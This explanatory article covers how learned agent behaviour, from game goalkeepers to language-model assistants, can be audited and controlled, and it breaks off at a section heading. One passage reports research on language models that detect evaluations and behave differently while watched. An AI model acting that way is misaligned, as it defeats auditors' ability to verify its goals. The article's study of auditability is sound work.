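# Auditing and Controlling Agents Whose Behaviour Is Learned from Data

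## Learned behaviour models, and what it means to audit or control one

A data-driven behaviour model is a program that produces an agent's actions. Developers fit it to examples or rewards instead of writing its rules by hand. An agent here is anything that takes in a situation, acts, and then faces the situation its action helped bring about. Developers use these models to control video-game characters, robots, simulated road traffic, and software assistants that read files and send emails.

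It is hard to check a learned agent's conduct against a standard because the agent has no written rules to read. It is also hard to change one thing the agent does, because no single line of code corresponds to that behaviour.

### A goalkeeper in two versions

The goalkeeper in Electronic Arts' football game *EA SPORTS FC 25* is a good first example because its developers have built it both by hand and with learning. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl et al., 2026) describes the older version, a finite state machine. To make one, a programmer lists the states, then writes the actions for each state and the conditions for moving between them. For example, an opponent's shot moves the goalkeeper from "positioning" to "saving". Positioning is itself a smaller state machine, with states such as closing the angle between a striker and the goal. Robot football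 has had state-machine goalkeepers since at least 2000, and a partly learned one dates from 1999 (*RoboCupSoccer Review*, 2023).

If a state-machine goalkeeper leaves a post open, a programmer can look up which state it was in and which condition put it there. But to cover every case, the developers had written a machine so large that they found it hard to extend, and the sudden switches between states made the goalkeeper's movement look unrealistic.

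The developers replaced the positioning part with a small neural network, a function with about 300,000 adjustable numbers called weights. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes the network. It takes in 110 numbers: 33 about the goalkeeper and its relation to the ball and the goal, 65 about the five opponents nearest the goal, and 12 about the four nearest teammates. It puts out three numbers, two for where to move and one for how hard. No part of the network is labelled "close the angle". The developers instead wrote a way of scoring the result, with the help of a professional goalkeeper. The agent earns points for saves and for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, and it loses points for jittery movement. They included the last two terms because a human goalkeeper has to save energy, while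 a simulated one never tires.

The technical vocabulary follows from this example. The function from what an agent observes to what it does is its policy, usually written π. Strictly, a policy returns probabilities: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. A trajectory is one run of the agent, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The stored log of a trajectory, with whatever context somebody kept, is a record. The scoring formula is the reward function, R(s, a), and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected value of

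R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goalkeeper's γ is 0.997, so a save 100 decisions later, or about eight seconds of play, still counts for 74% as much as an immediate one. Training can therefore credit a step that the goalkeeper took well before the shot.

Imitation learning needs no score. A developer collects demonstrations, which are pairs of a situation and the action somebody took in it, and adjusts the policy until it gives those actions a high probability. The simplest form is called behavioural cloning. Imitation learning suits designers who can show what "moves like a professional" means but can't write a formula for it. It usually takes a lot of demonstrations, though, and Sestini and colleagues point out that these are hard to collect while a game is still changing. The two methods can also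 overlap. The goalkeeper's developers fed in recorded play from the old state machine early in each phase of training, as experience for the learner to score and improve on.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data or situations, such as those where testers saw the goalkeeper fail. The learning signal is everything in the data, rewards and updates that pushes a model towards some behaviour.

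### From rules to data

Designers have also moved from rules to learning from data in other fields where an agent has to behave like a person. Oralbayeva, Aly and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Communicative Behaviour Generation*, reviewed 53 papers on how robots and virtual characters speak, nod, gesture and make faces. Rules dominated that field for years, and they still work well when an agent has one or a few channels of behaviour, but the number of rules climbs quickly as designers add channels. If an agent has five head movements, five facial expressions and five hand gestures, a designer who wants a rule for every combination has to write 125, and a fourth channel with five options raises that to 625.

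Rules also miss natural variation. People don't nod exactly the same way each time they say the same sentence, but a simple rule produces the same nod whenever its condition holds. The survey describes a model by Greenwood and colleagues that learns from recordings and then samples its output, so one stretch of speech can lead to many different head movements. Some patterns are also close to impossible to write as rules. Rhythm, pitch, gaze and posture vary together in ways that a network can fit from data but a person would struggle to describe in words, let alone code.

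But the rules also stated what the behaviour should be. Without them, somebody has to specify it separately, and this has gone less well. Oralbayeva and colleagues report that researchers still lack a credible measure of whether generated head motion is good or appropriate, and that test sets are generally small. One study they cover tested its model on 63 utterances from a single speaker.

The goalkeeper's developers made a similar trade-off. Sestini and colleagues argue that developers using a reward function can change behaviour by changing the reward, and perhaps the training situations, and then retraining, whereas changing a large state machine takes a deep understanding of the existing code and may break it. That is an advantage, but retraining adjusts weights throughout the network, including those behind behaviour that nobody wanted to change. They also concede that learned models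 often behave as black boxes. They recommend putting learned components inside hand-written systems, as in the goalkeeper, where the network handles positioning within a larger hand-written program.

### Agents built on language models

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompt, calls the model, runs any tool the model's output specifies, and feeds the result back to the model.

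The definitions used for the goalkeeper also apply to a language-model agent, except that the policy's input is the agent's history. The goalkeeper's developers chose its 110 inputs to cover everything relevant about the situation, but a language-model agent receives only fragments at each step, such as a web page or a database reply. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines the policy as a function from the history to probabilities over actions, which are mostly text.

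*Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two components to the standard scheme: tools, with an interface that fixes how a call runs and what it returns, and a memory, with a rule for updating it. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) describes a single step of such an agent. The agent reads the relevant context m from its memory, samples an action from π(a | o, m), where o is the current observation, and then appends a summary of the step to its memory.

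Training fits the scheme too. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which amounts to imitation learning with the writers as demonstrators. The developer then fine-tunes the model, often using reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

An audit of the model alone covers only part of the agent, because the additions also affect how the agent behaves. The agent's memory, for example, changes from run to run, so the same weights can produce different behaviour on different days.

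### What an auditor may ask

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation that is based on evidence and typically measures a system against a standard fixed in advance. For the goalkeeper, part of the standard is a suite of small tests. One test checks whether the goalkeeper moves towards the right post when a striker threatens it. For an office assistant, the standard might be a privacy rule.

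*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the second kind. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. An auditor could then ask three different questions.

The evidence of what the agent did is the record of which customer files it opened, what it sent to the outside service, and whether a person approved the email. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) stresses that even a perfect record is limited. Replaying the recorded steps can verify the record, but it can't establish why the agent made its decisions.

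To find out what in the model produced the action, an auditor has to look inside the network. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes how a model gets from situation to action. The model turns the situation into an internal representation, a pattern of numbers at some layer of the network, and uses it to compute the probabilities of the available actions. In the email case, an auditor would want to know whether the network encoded that the data were confidential and, if so, whether that influenced the decision to send.

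An auditor can ask what in training produced the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast the question "why did a model do X on Y input" with "why did the model develop this behavior?", and regard the second as more scientific. The evidence for answering it is the training data, the rewards, and versions of the model saved during training. For example, a model may include customer details in its emails because the people who rated its practice emails during training preferred the ones with more of them.

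Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The company may establish exactly which details the agent sent and still not know whether it would send them again. Having the network or the training logs doesn't answer much by itself either. Liu describes a saved network as an opaque function from observations to actions, and a training log as evidence that a procedure ran. The questions also require different kinds of access. A company that rents its model from a developer may have complete logs of the email incident but no way to inspect the weights or the training data.

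Auditability means the properties of a system that make an audit possible, but authors disagree about which properties to include. Verma and colleagues use the term broadly, to cover documentation, traceable data and access to logs across development, testing and deployment. They distinguish it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, people's ability to understand how it works. On their account, a system can be auditable even if nobody can explain its inner workings.

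*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, uses a narrower definition in its companion report on agents: authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The companion report asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans that the agent rejected. Nian and colleagues likewise concentrate on tool calls, file operations, approvals and similar events, and leave out the model's full internal state. Both definitions mostly help auditors establish what the agent did. A vendor could satisfy both and still have no evidence about training to give an auditor. Liu, who works on reinforcement learning, would replace the single grade with separate tests of six properties, because a system can pass some and fail others.

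### What it means to control an agent

For a game designer, control means being able to deliberately change a specific part of an agent's behaviour. The designer who specifies the behaviour, the developer who trains the model, and the end user who lives or works with the result may each want this control. The methods available to them differ in how deeply they intervene in the agent.

- A person can give an instruction. Agents have to learn to follow instructions like anything else. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), a model that reads images and writes text looks at stretches of the agent's own play and labels each with an instruction that fits it. Training then teaches the agent to reproduce those stretches when it receives the instruction, and rewards it for doing well at the task.
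- A person can set a parameter. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes agents for the game *Horizon Forbidden West* that fight in a choice of styles, which a person can select during play. The task stays the same and the manner changes, much as an adverb modifies a verb. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an operator enters behaviour settings separately for each simulated road user.
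- A person can give a demonstration. With a language model, a few examples in the prompt may be enough, and the weights stay as they are. With most other agents, somebody has to record the demonstrations and train on them.
- A developer can change the reward function and train again, as the goalkeeper's developers do.
- A developer can retrain the model on different data or in different situations, from scratch if need be.

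Instructions and parameters are quick to change and leave the weights alone, but they can only produce behaviour that somebody prepared in training. The selectable fighting styles exist because developers built training situations that rewarded each one. If a player wants a different style, someone has to change the rewards or the data and retrain the agent. Retraining can in principle produce any behaviour, but it acts on the whole network, so it can also have off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour.

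There are four main views on how to make learned agents easier to check and correct. Some engineers would build behaviour from parts that people can read, such as behaviour trees (hand-written trees of conditions and actions), and confine learning to small pieces within them. Others would judge the agent by its records and by tests, without looking inside the network. Interpretability researchers, who study networks' internals, would find the representations behind an action and adjust them, for instance by activation steering, which adds a vector to those representations while the model runs. Researchers such as Biderman and colleagues would change the data the model learns from during training.

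## Why a learned sequence of actions is hard to audit

The same difficulties affect all four approaches. An agent can produce far more sequences of actions than anyone can check, and small errors build up over a run. The same behaviour also fits many different goals, and an explanation of one action usually doesn't explain the whole sequence.

### Too many sequences to check

If an agent chooses between two actions at each step, a run of 500 steps has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10²⁵ of them. The goalkeeper makes 500 decisions in only about 40 seconds of play, and each time it picks a direction and an effort rather than one of two actions.

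Most of these sequences will never happen, but an auditor who checked the policy one situation at a time instead would still have too many cases to check. The goalkeeper's network takes in 110 numbers, and even if the auditor rounded each of them to ten levels, there would be 10¹¹⁰ combinations. Most of those never happen either, but nobody has a list of the ones that do, because they depend on how the opponents play.

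In practice, auditors sort situations into groups and test a few from each. This works if the agent treats the members of a group alike. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021), in *Interrogating the Black Box*, point out that learning systems often don't, because similar inputs can lead to outputs with different properties, and so can identical inputs at different times. Their example is a film recommender that, given any independently produced action film with a female director, must recommend a list covering at least ten genres. It may pass on one such film and fail on the next. They also note that tests only cover what the developers thought of. Testing runs at random avoids this limit, but even a large random sample is weak evidence about rare failures.

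### Small errors build up

If an agent has a 1% chance of a slip at each step, and the slips are independent, its chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 500 steps, the chance is above 99%.

This calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. For an agent trained by behavioural cloning, that's often too optimistic. Demonstrations show only the situations that the expert got into. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of steering back from the verge. Once the clone drifts towards the verge, its training data barely covers the situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further off course.

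Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the run. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the chance that the clone departs from the expert's action in a situation the expert would meet. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

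Roughly, the bound grows with the square of T because the clone has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at each of the T steps, and in the worst case everything after that goes wrong too, adding up to T mistakes. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, mistakes that didn't lead to others would add about 0.1 per run, but the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the run raises these figures to 0.2 and 40. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss does grow this fast for some tasks.

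An auditor measures ε by comparing the clone with demonstrations that the developers held back from training, but the same ε can go with very different numbers of mistakes in use. Much depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most uTε if ε is the error rate in situations that the clone itself reaches and any single mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. Their training method, DAgger, aims for a low error rate in those situations. The developer runs the clone, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage, since the agent practises in situations that its own actions brought about.

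Later work found that cloning doesn't always have this problem. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the clone by log(1/p) when it gave probability p to the expert's action. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss. With n demonstrations, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

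8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the run doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

The proof uses the chance that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in a run, whereas the older analysis used the average error per step. Until they first disagree, the clone and the expert are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whether one follows the clone's run or the expert's. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, and training with the logarithmic loss makes such runs rarer as n grows, however long they are. The older bound still holds. If an auditor knows only that the average error per step is ε, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run could be as high as Tε, and multiplying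 by R = T gives T²ε again.

The result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's own policy, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the clone uses the same weights at every step. If the clone has a separate policy for each step, or the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the run's length. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot, Walker2d, and an Atari game, BeamRider. With rewards rescaled to make runs of different lengths comparable, the clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

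Continuous actions add a further difficulty. A clone can match an expert's choice of word or button exactly, but a steering angle is a real number, so the clone will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed seemingly easy tasks in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and deterministically. In these tasks, any clone that is also smooth and deterministic makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

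The proof uses two worlds, each with its own expert. The demonstrations aren't enough to determine which world the clone is in, and corrections that stabilise one world destabilise the other. A clone that imitates the expert closely will therefore amplify its own errors in at least one of them. In a simulation of such a task, sending no control input eventually did better than every learned policy.

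Some common robotics techniques help, such as having the policy commit to blocks of several actions at a time or sample its actions from a richer distribution, as "diffusion policies" do. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, so that disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

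These are worst cases, and Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. So an auditor can't use the error rate on demonstrations to work out how much errors will build up. That depends on the task, the data and the training method. The direct way to find out is to count mistakes in the agent's own runs.

### The same conduct fits many goals

An auditor with complete records of what an agent did may still want to know what the agent was aiming at, because that would help predict its behaviour in situations the records don't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes its central problem, degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere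 makes every policy optimal.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show by counting that a policy does not provide enough information to determine the reward function behind it. With n situations and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. A policy has k probabilities in each situation, but they must add up to 1, so it supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few. With ten situations and three actions, the auditor has 20 numbers from which to work out 30.

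They also proved that the missing numbers can be anything. Their agents maximise reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping their choices varied. Take any function v that assigns a value to each situation. Then the reward function

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average v of the next situation)

leads to exactly the policy π, and v(s) is the total the agent can expect from situation s onwards. An agent may take an action because it pays immediately or because of where it leads, and its conduct doesn't separate the two. The goalkeeper might stay between the ball and the centre of the goal because it earns points for being there, or because it makes more saves from there. Its developers know that both are true, since they wrote the reward function. Someone who had only watched it play would not.

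This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes, such as reproducing the same behaviour in the same environment. It causes trouble when someone applies the inferred reward to a new environment (*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2025), as auditors usually want to do.

Extra information can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues showed that two policies for the same reward are typically enough, if the agents discount the future differently or act in sufficiently different environments. The auditor can then recover the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. But the theorem requires an agent that acts optimally in both environments. A trained network with fixed weights may keep following its old policy in the new environment, so the auditor would have to retrain it there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes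 the alternative, which is to restrict the form of the reward function or fix the undetermined part by convention. A convention gives the auditor a single answer, but no evidence that it is right.

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They were writing about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. If p can be anything, then every reward function fits every policy. Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

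- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whichever action pays most immediately.
- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whichever action pays least.

A goalkeeper agent that saves nearly every shot could be trying to save them and succeeding, or trying to let them in and failing.

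Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an auditor can't rule out the second story, however absurd it seems, by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. A few more lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the three pairs, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no code, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The sensible explanation of a person probably takes more code than the three pairs, since it has to state which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help. An assumption about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a likely goal does help, but the observations can't supply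 it.

For a learned agent, one such assumption is that training made it fairly good at earning its reward. This is reasonable in situations like those in training, but weaker in unfamiliar ones, where the auditor most needs help.

Knowing that an agent is competent and what its goal is may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It tries to get as many good outcomes as possible, and it has learned exactly how often each treatment works in its usual patients. Someone now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. The table gives the share of good outcomes, calculated from the paper's equations, under two models of the world that the AI might have learned.

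| Patients | Model 1, treatment A | Model 1, treatment B | Model 2, treatment A | Model 2, treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual patients | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the blood-pressure drug | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The AI prefers treatment B for its usual patients under both models, so an auditor can't use any record of its past decisions to distinguish them. For patients on the drug, it would choose B under the first model and A under the second. The models can differ because the usual patients all had their natural blood pressure, so the data don't determine what happens when a drug changes it. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an auditor can rule out some decisions. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were common in the observed data, but in this example the auditor can't rule out either treatment.

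One practical response is to report a range of goals instead of a single one. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried this on a language model they had trained to produce less toxic text. They compared its completions with those of the original model and inferred a probability distribution over reward functions, updating it with each batch of evidence. As a check, they trained the original model on the average inferred reward, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real reward. But they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, so the range covers only rewards of that form. They also treated each completion as a single action, so their method doesn't yet handle sequences of actions.

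Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour also usually assumes that the agent acts the same way whether or not it is being observed. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it. A finite amount of observed behaviour may not be enough to identify such a model's goal, even where the classical theory implies it would be.

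### One action and the course it belongs to

Many tools for explaining neural networks work on one output at a time. For an agent, such a tool might produce a map highlighting the parts of the screen that most affected its last move. In *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, Gimenez-Abalos (2024) argues that people can't understand a course of action from a series of these maps. They have to guess the agent's purpose, and they may guess wrong by treating the agent as if it were a person. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, for example, a map might show that an agent moved right because of a free square next to it. Even if that is correct, the map doesn't show that the agent was taking soup to the serving counter.

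Policy graphs describe behaviour over time. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah introduced them in 2017, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have extended them. An analyst watches the agent and sorts what it encounters into a manageable number of situations, such as "holding soup, counter to the right", which become the nodes of the graph. The analyst then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and how often each situation follows. If the agent was in a situation 200 times and moved right 180 times, that move has a probability of 0.9 in the graph. This works for any agent, because the analyst doesn't need to look inside it.

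An analyst can use the graph to find the situations in which the agent performs a given action. The analyst can also choose a goal, such as delivering soup, and trace the steps the agent takes to reach it. The agent moves right, then down, then interacts with the counter, and the graph shows how each step changes the situation. The analyst can then explain a single move right by the goal it served. As of 2024, Gimenez-Abalos was still working on explaining why an agent pursues one goal before another, such as delivering soup before putting an onion in the pot.

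With this method, the analyst has to decide in advance which differences between situations matter, and the graph can't show anything that depends on a difference left out. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues studied agents that cooperate with a simulated human and found that the explanations were less reliable when the graph lacked information needed for cooperation. The analyst also suggests the goal, and the same path may serve several goals.

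Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a graph is accurate. Gimenez-Abalos proposes turning the graph into an agent and letting it play. If it scores as well as the original, he infers that the graph has captured the behaviour that matters for the task. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, gives good reason to doubt this. Policies that behave radically differently can earn the same score, so an agent built from the graph could play well even if the graph misdescribes the original.

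Close agreement on single actions isn't enough either. Bewley reports an experiment in which decision trees (branching sets of simple rules) learned to copy programs that drive cars. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the actions in a test set, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Small differences in action led to different situations, as they do for a clone. Researchers have also tested how well such descriptions predict what an agent does next.

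### What people and ordinary software have in common with learned models

A hand-written program with 500 yes-or-no branches in a row also has 2⁵⁰⁰ paths, and its tests also cover only what somebody thought of, but an engineer can read the branches. If a branch depends only on whether the ball is in the penalty area, the engineer can read it once and account for every path on which the ball is outside the area. The goalkeeper's 300,000 weights contain no such statement, so an auditor has much less basis for treating two situations as the same.

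*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists who infer people's preferences from their choices face the same ambiguity as auditors who infer a machine's goals from its actions, with nearly the same mathematics. Economists make progress by adding assumptions. For example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there was little past variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues assumed that Danish car owners choose rationally, estimated their preferences on that basis, and used the result to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise revenue, reduce emissions and leave most citizens better off.

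People judge each other's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions may not apply to a network that learned very differently. A footballer facing an unfamiliar attack will probably do something other footballers can understand, but nobody has comparable grounds for expecting that of a network outside its training data.

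Learned models are easier to study than people in one respect. An auditor with access to a model and its simulator can put the agent back in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, whereas an economist can't rerun the same year in Denmark with a lower car tax.

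## The case for building behaviour from parts people can read

Some researchers conclude that developers shouldn't use a model where its behaviour matters if nobody can read its rules. Others accept learned components, as long as a readable program controls when each one runs.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for fully readable models. A common alternative is to train a black box and then fit a second, simpler model to its outputs as an explanation. Rudin objects that the second model can't match the first everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and a judge or doctor can't tell which cases those are.

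A second model that matches the first one's outputs may calculate them differently. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. They fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. The simple model could therefore use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS had calculated them without it.

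She would instead use a model short enough to read. An algorithm called CORELS found one with three rules for the same task. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes because they need fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

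CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that readable models can take a lot of work and expertise to build. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. She also proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists.

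Her examples are mostly single predictions from facts people already understand, not long sequences of decisions like the goalkeeper's. For games, Sestini and colleagues hold a less strict version of this view, in which a hand-written program can include learned parts.

### State machines, planners and behaviour trees

A finite state machine, like the old goalkeeper's, is simple and takes little compute to run, but the number of possible transitions grows quickly with the number of states. With 10 states, a programmer may have to consider up to 90 transitions, and an eleventh state adds up to 20 more.

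In goal-oriented action planning, the designer states what must be true before each action and what the action changes, and a search program chooses the order of the actions. "Unlock the door" requires a key, and "fetch the key" provides one. If the goal is an open door, the program works backwards from it and plans to fetch the key and then unlock the door. A person can read every action but has to run the search to find out which plan the agent will follow. The search can also take a lot of computation, since 20 actions make 3.2 million possible sequences of five.

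In a behaviour tree, the designer does write down the order. The leaves of the tree either check a condition or carry out an action, and the inner nodes decide which leaf comes next. The program goes through the tree from the top many times a second, and each pass is a tick. Every node it visits returns success, failure or "running", which means that an action needs more time. There are two main kinds of inner node:

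- A sequence goes through its children in order and stops at the first one that doesn't succeed.
- A fallback, which game developers call a selector, goes through its children in order and stops at the first one that doesn't fail.

Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*, use a small grid world in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A behaviour tree for a simplified version could look like this:

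- Sequence
  - Fallback
    - Is the door open?
    - Sequence
      - Fallback
        - Is the agent holding the key?
        - Fetch the key
      - Unlock the door
  - Walk to the goal

On the first tick, the program starts at the top and reaches "Is the door open?", which fails. The fallback above it then tries its second child, where "Is the agent holding the key?" also fails. That leaves "Fetch the key", which makes the agent take a step towards the key and returns "running". Every node above also returns "running", so the tick ends before the program reaches "Walk to the goal". The table shows how a run might continue, though in practice each row would last for many ticks.

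| Stage | Situation | Door open? | Holding the key? | Leaf that acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent has just started | No | No | Fetch the key |
| 2 | The agent has picked up the key | No | Yes | Unlock the door |
| 3 | The agent has dropped the key on the way | No | No | Fetch the key |
| 4 | The agent has picked up the key again | No | Yes | Unlock the door |
| 5 | The agent has opened the door | Yes | Not checked | Walk to the goal |

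At stage 3 the agent goes back for the key, although the designer wrote no rule about dropping it. The program rechecks the conditions on every tick, so it detects that the agent no longer has the key. In a state machine, the designer would have needed to add a transition from "unlocking" back to "fetching".

Suppose the designer wants the agent to get the key from a guard, and replaces "Fetch the key" with "Ask the guard for the key". This changes what the agent does at stages 1 and 3, but not at the other stages, where the program never reaches that leaf. The designer can work this out before running anything, because the leaf only acts when the door is closed and the agent has no key. Nobody can work out the effects of a change to the goalkeeper's weights in this way.

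The edit may still have indirect effects. The agent will now approach the door from the guard's post, and if "Unlock the door" only works from the other side, it will fail even though nobody changed that part.

Behaviour trees also have limits. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31 studies of behaviour trees in robotics and found that classical trees are modular, readable and quick to react, but that designers usually have to write the robot's responses into the tree in advance. A classical tree isn't enough if the robot has to reason about uncertainty, learn, or reorganise its tree while it runs.

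### Learned parts inside a behaviour tree

Soldiers in Electronic Arts' shooter *Battlefield 6* are controlled by a behaviour tree combined with goal-oriented planning. They navigate with a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces they can walk on, and often follow their paths rigidly. Sestini and colleagues replaced the tree's movement leaf with a small neural network and kept the hand-written aiming and shooting. The network receives a 50-by-50 map that marks the soldier, the terrain, obstacles and the next waypoint. Training rewarded it for getting closer to the waypoint and penalised it for hitting obstacles. Training used up to 240 soldiers at once and took about two hours.

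The developers then ran 20 one-on-one duels against a fully hand-written soldier, and the soldier with learned movement won 11. They conclude that the two perform similarly. The result is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence because a soldier with a true win rate anywhere from about 32% to 77% could plausibly have won 11 of 20 duels. The developers' main aim was more natural movement, and they report that the learned paths were smoother and more like a human player's.

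The hand-written tree still limits what the network can do. The network moves the soldier but can't fire a weapon. If the soldier keeps walking into walls, a developer knows which part to retrain. But the movement network is no easier to read than the goalkeeper's. Sestini and colleagues trained it separately from the rest of the tree. They describe training several learned parts of a hand-written program together as an unsolved problem, and they don't yet know the best way to hand control from one part to another.

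In *Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning*, Gotojuch (2025) tried a similar design on *60 Seconds!*, a commercial game in which players scavenge a house for supplies. The thesis draws on 8,244,111 recorded runs by real players. Gotojuch grouped the players by skill and used the play of the top-scoring 7% to divide the agent's task into parts. Small learned models handled some of these parts inside a behaviour tree.

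Gotojuch compared the agent with 18,947 human players. The agent pursued the game's objectives competently in situations new to it but didn't outperform the humans. Gotojuch attributes this to the learned models, whose training suffered from unstable software, limited observations and data recorded from the agent's own viewpoint. The tree worked as intended but couldn't make up for the poorly trained models.

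### Behaviour trees that score and diagnose

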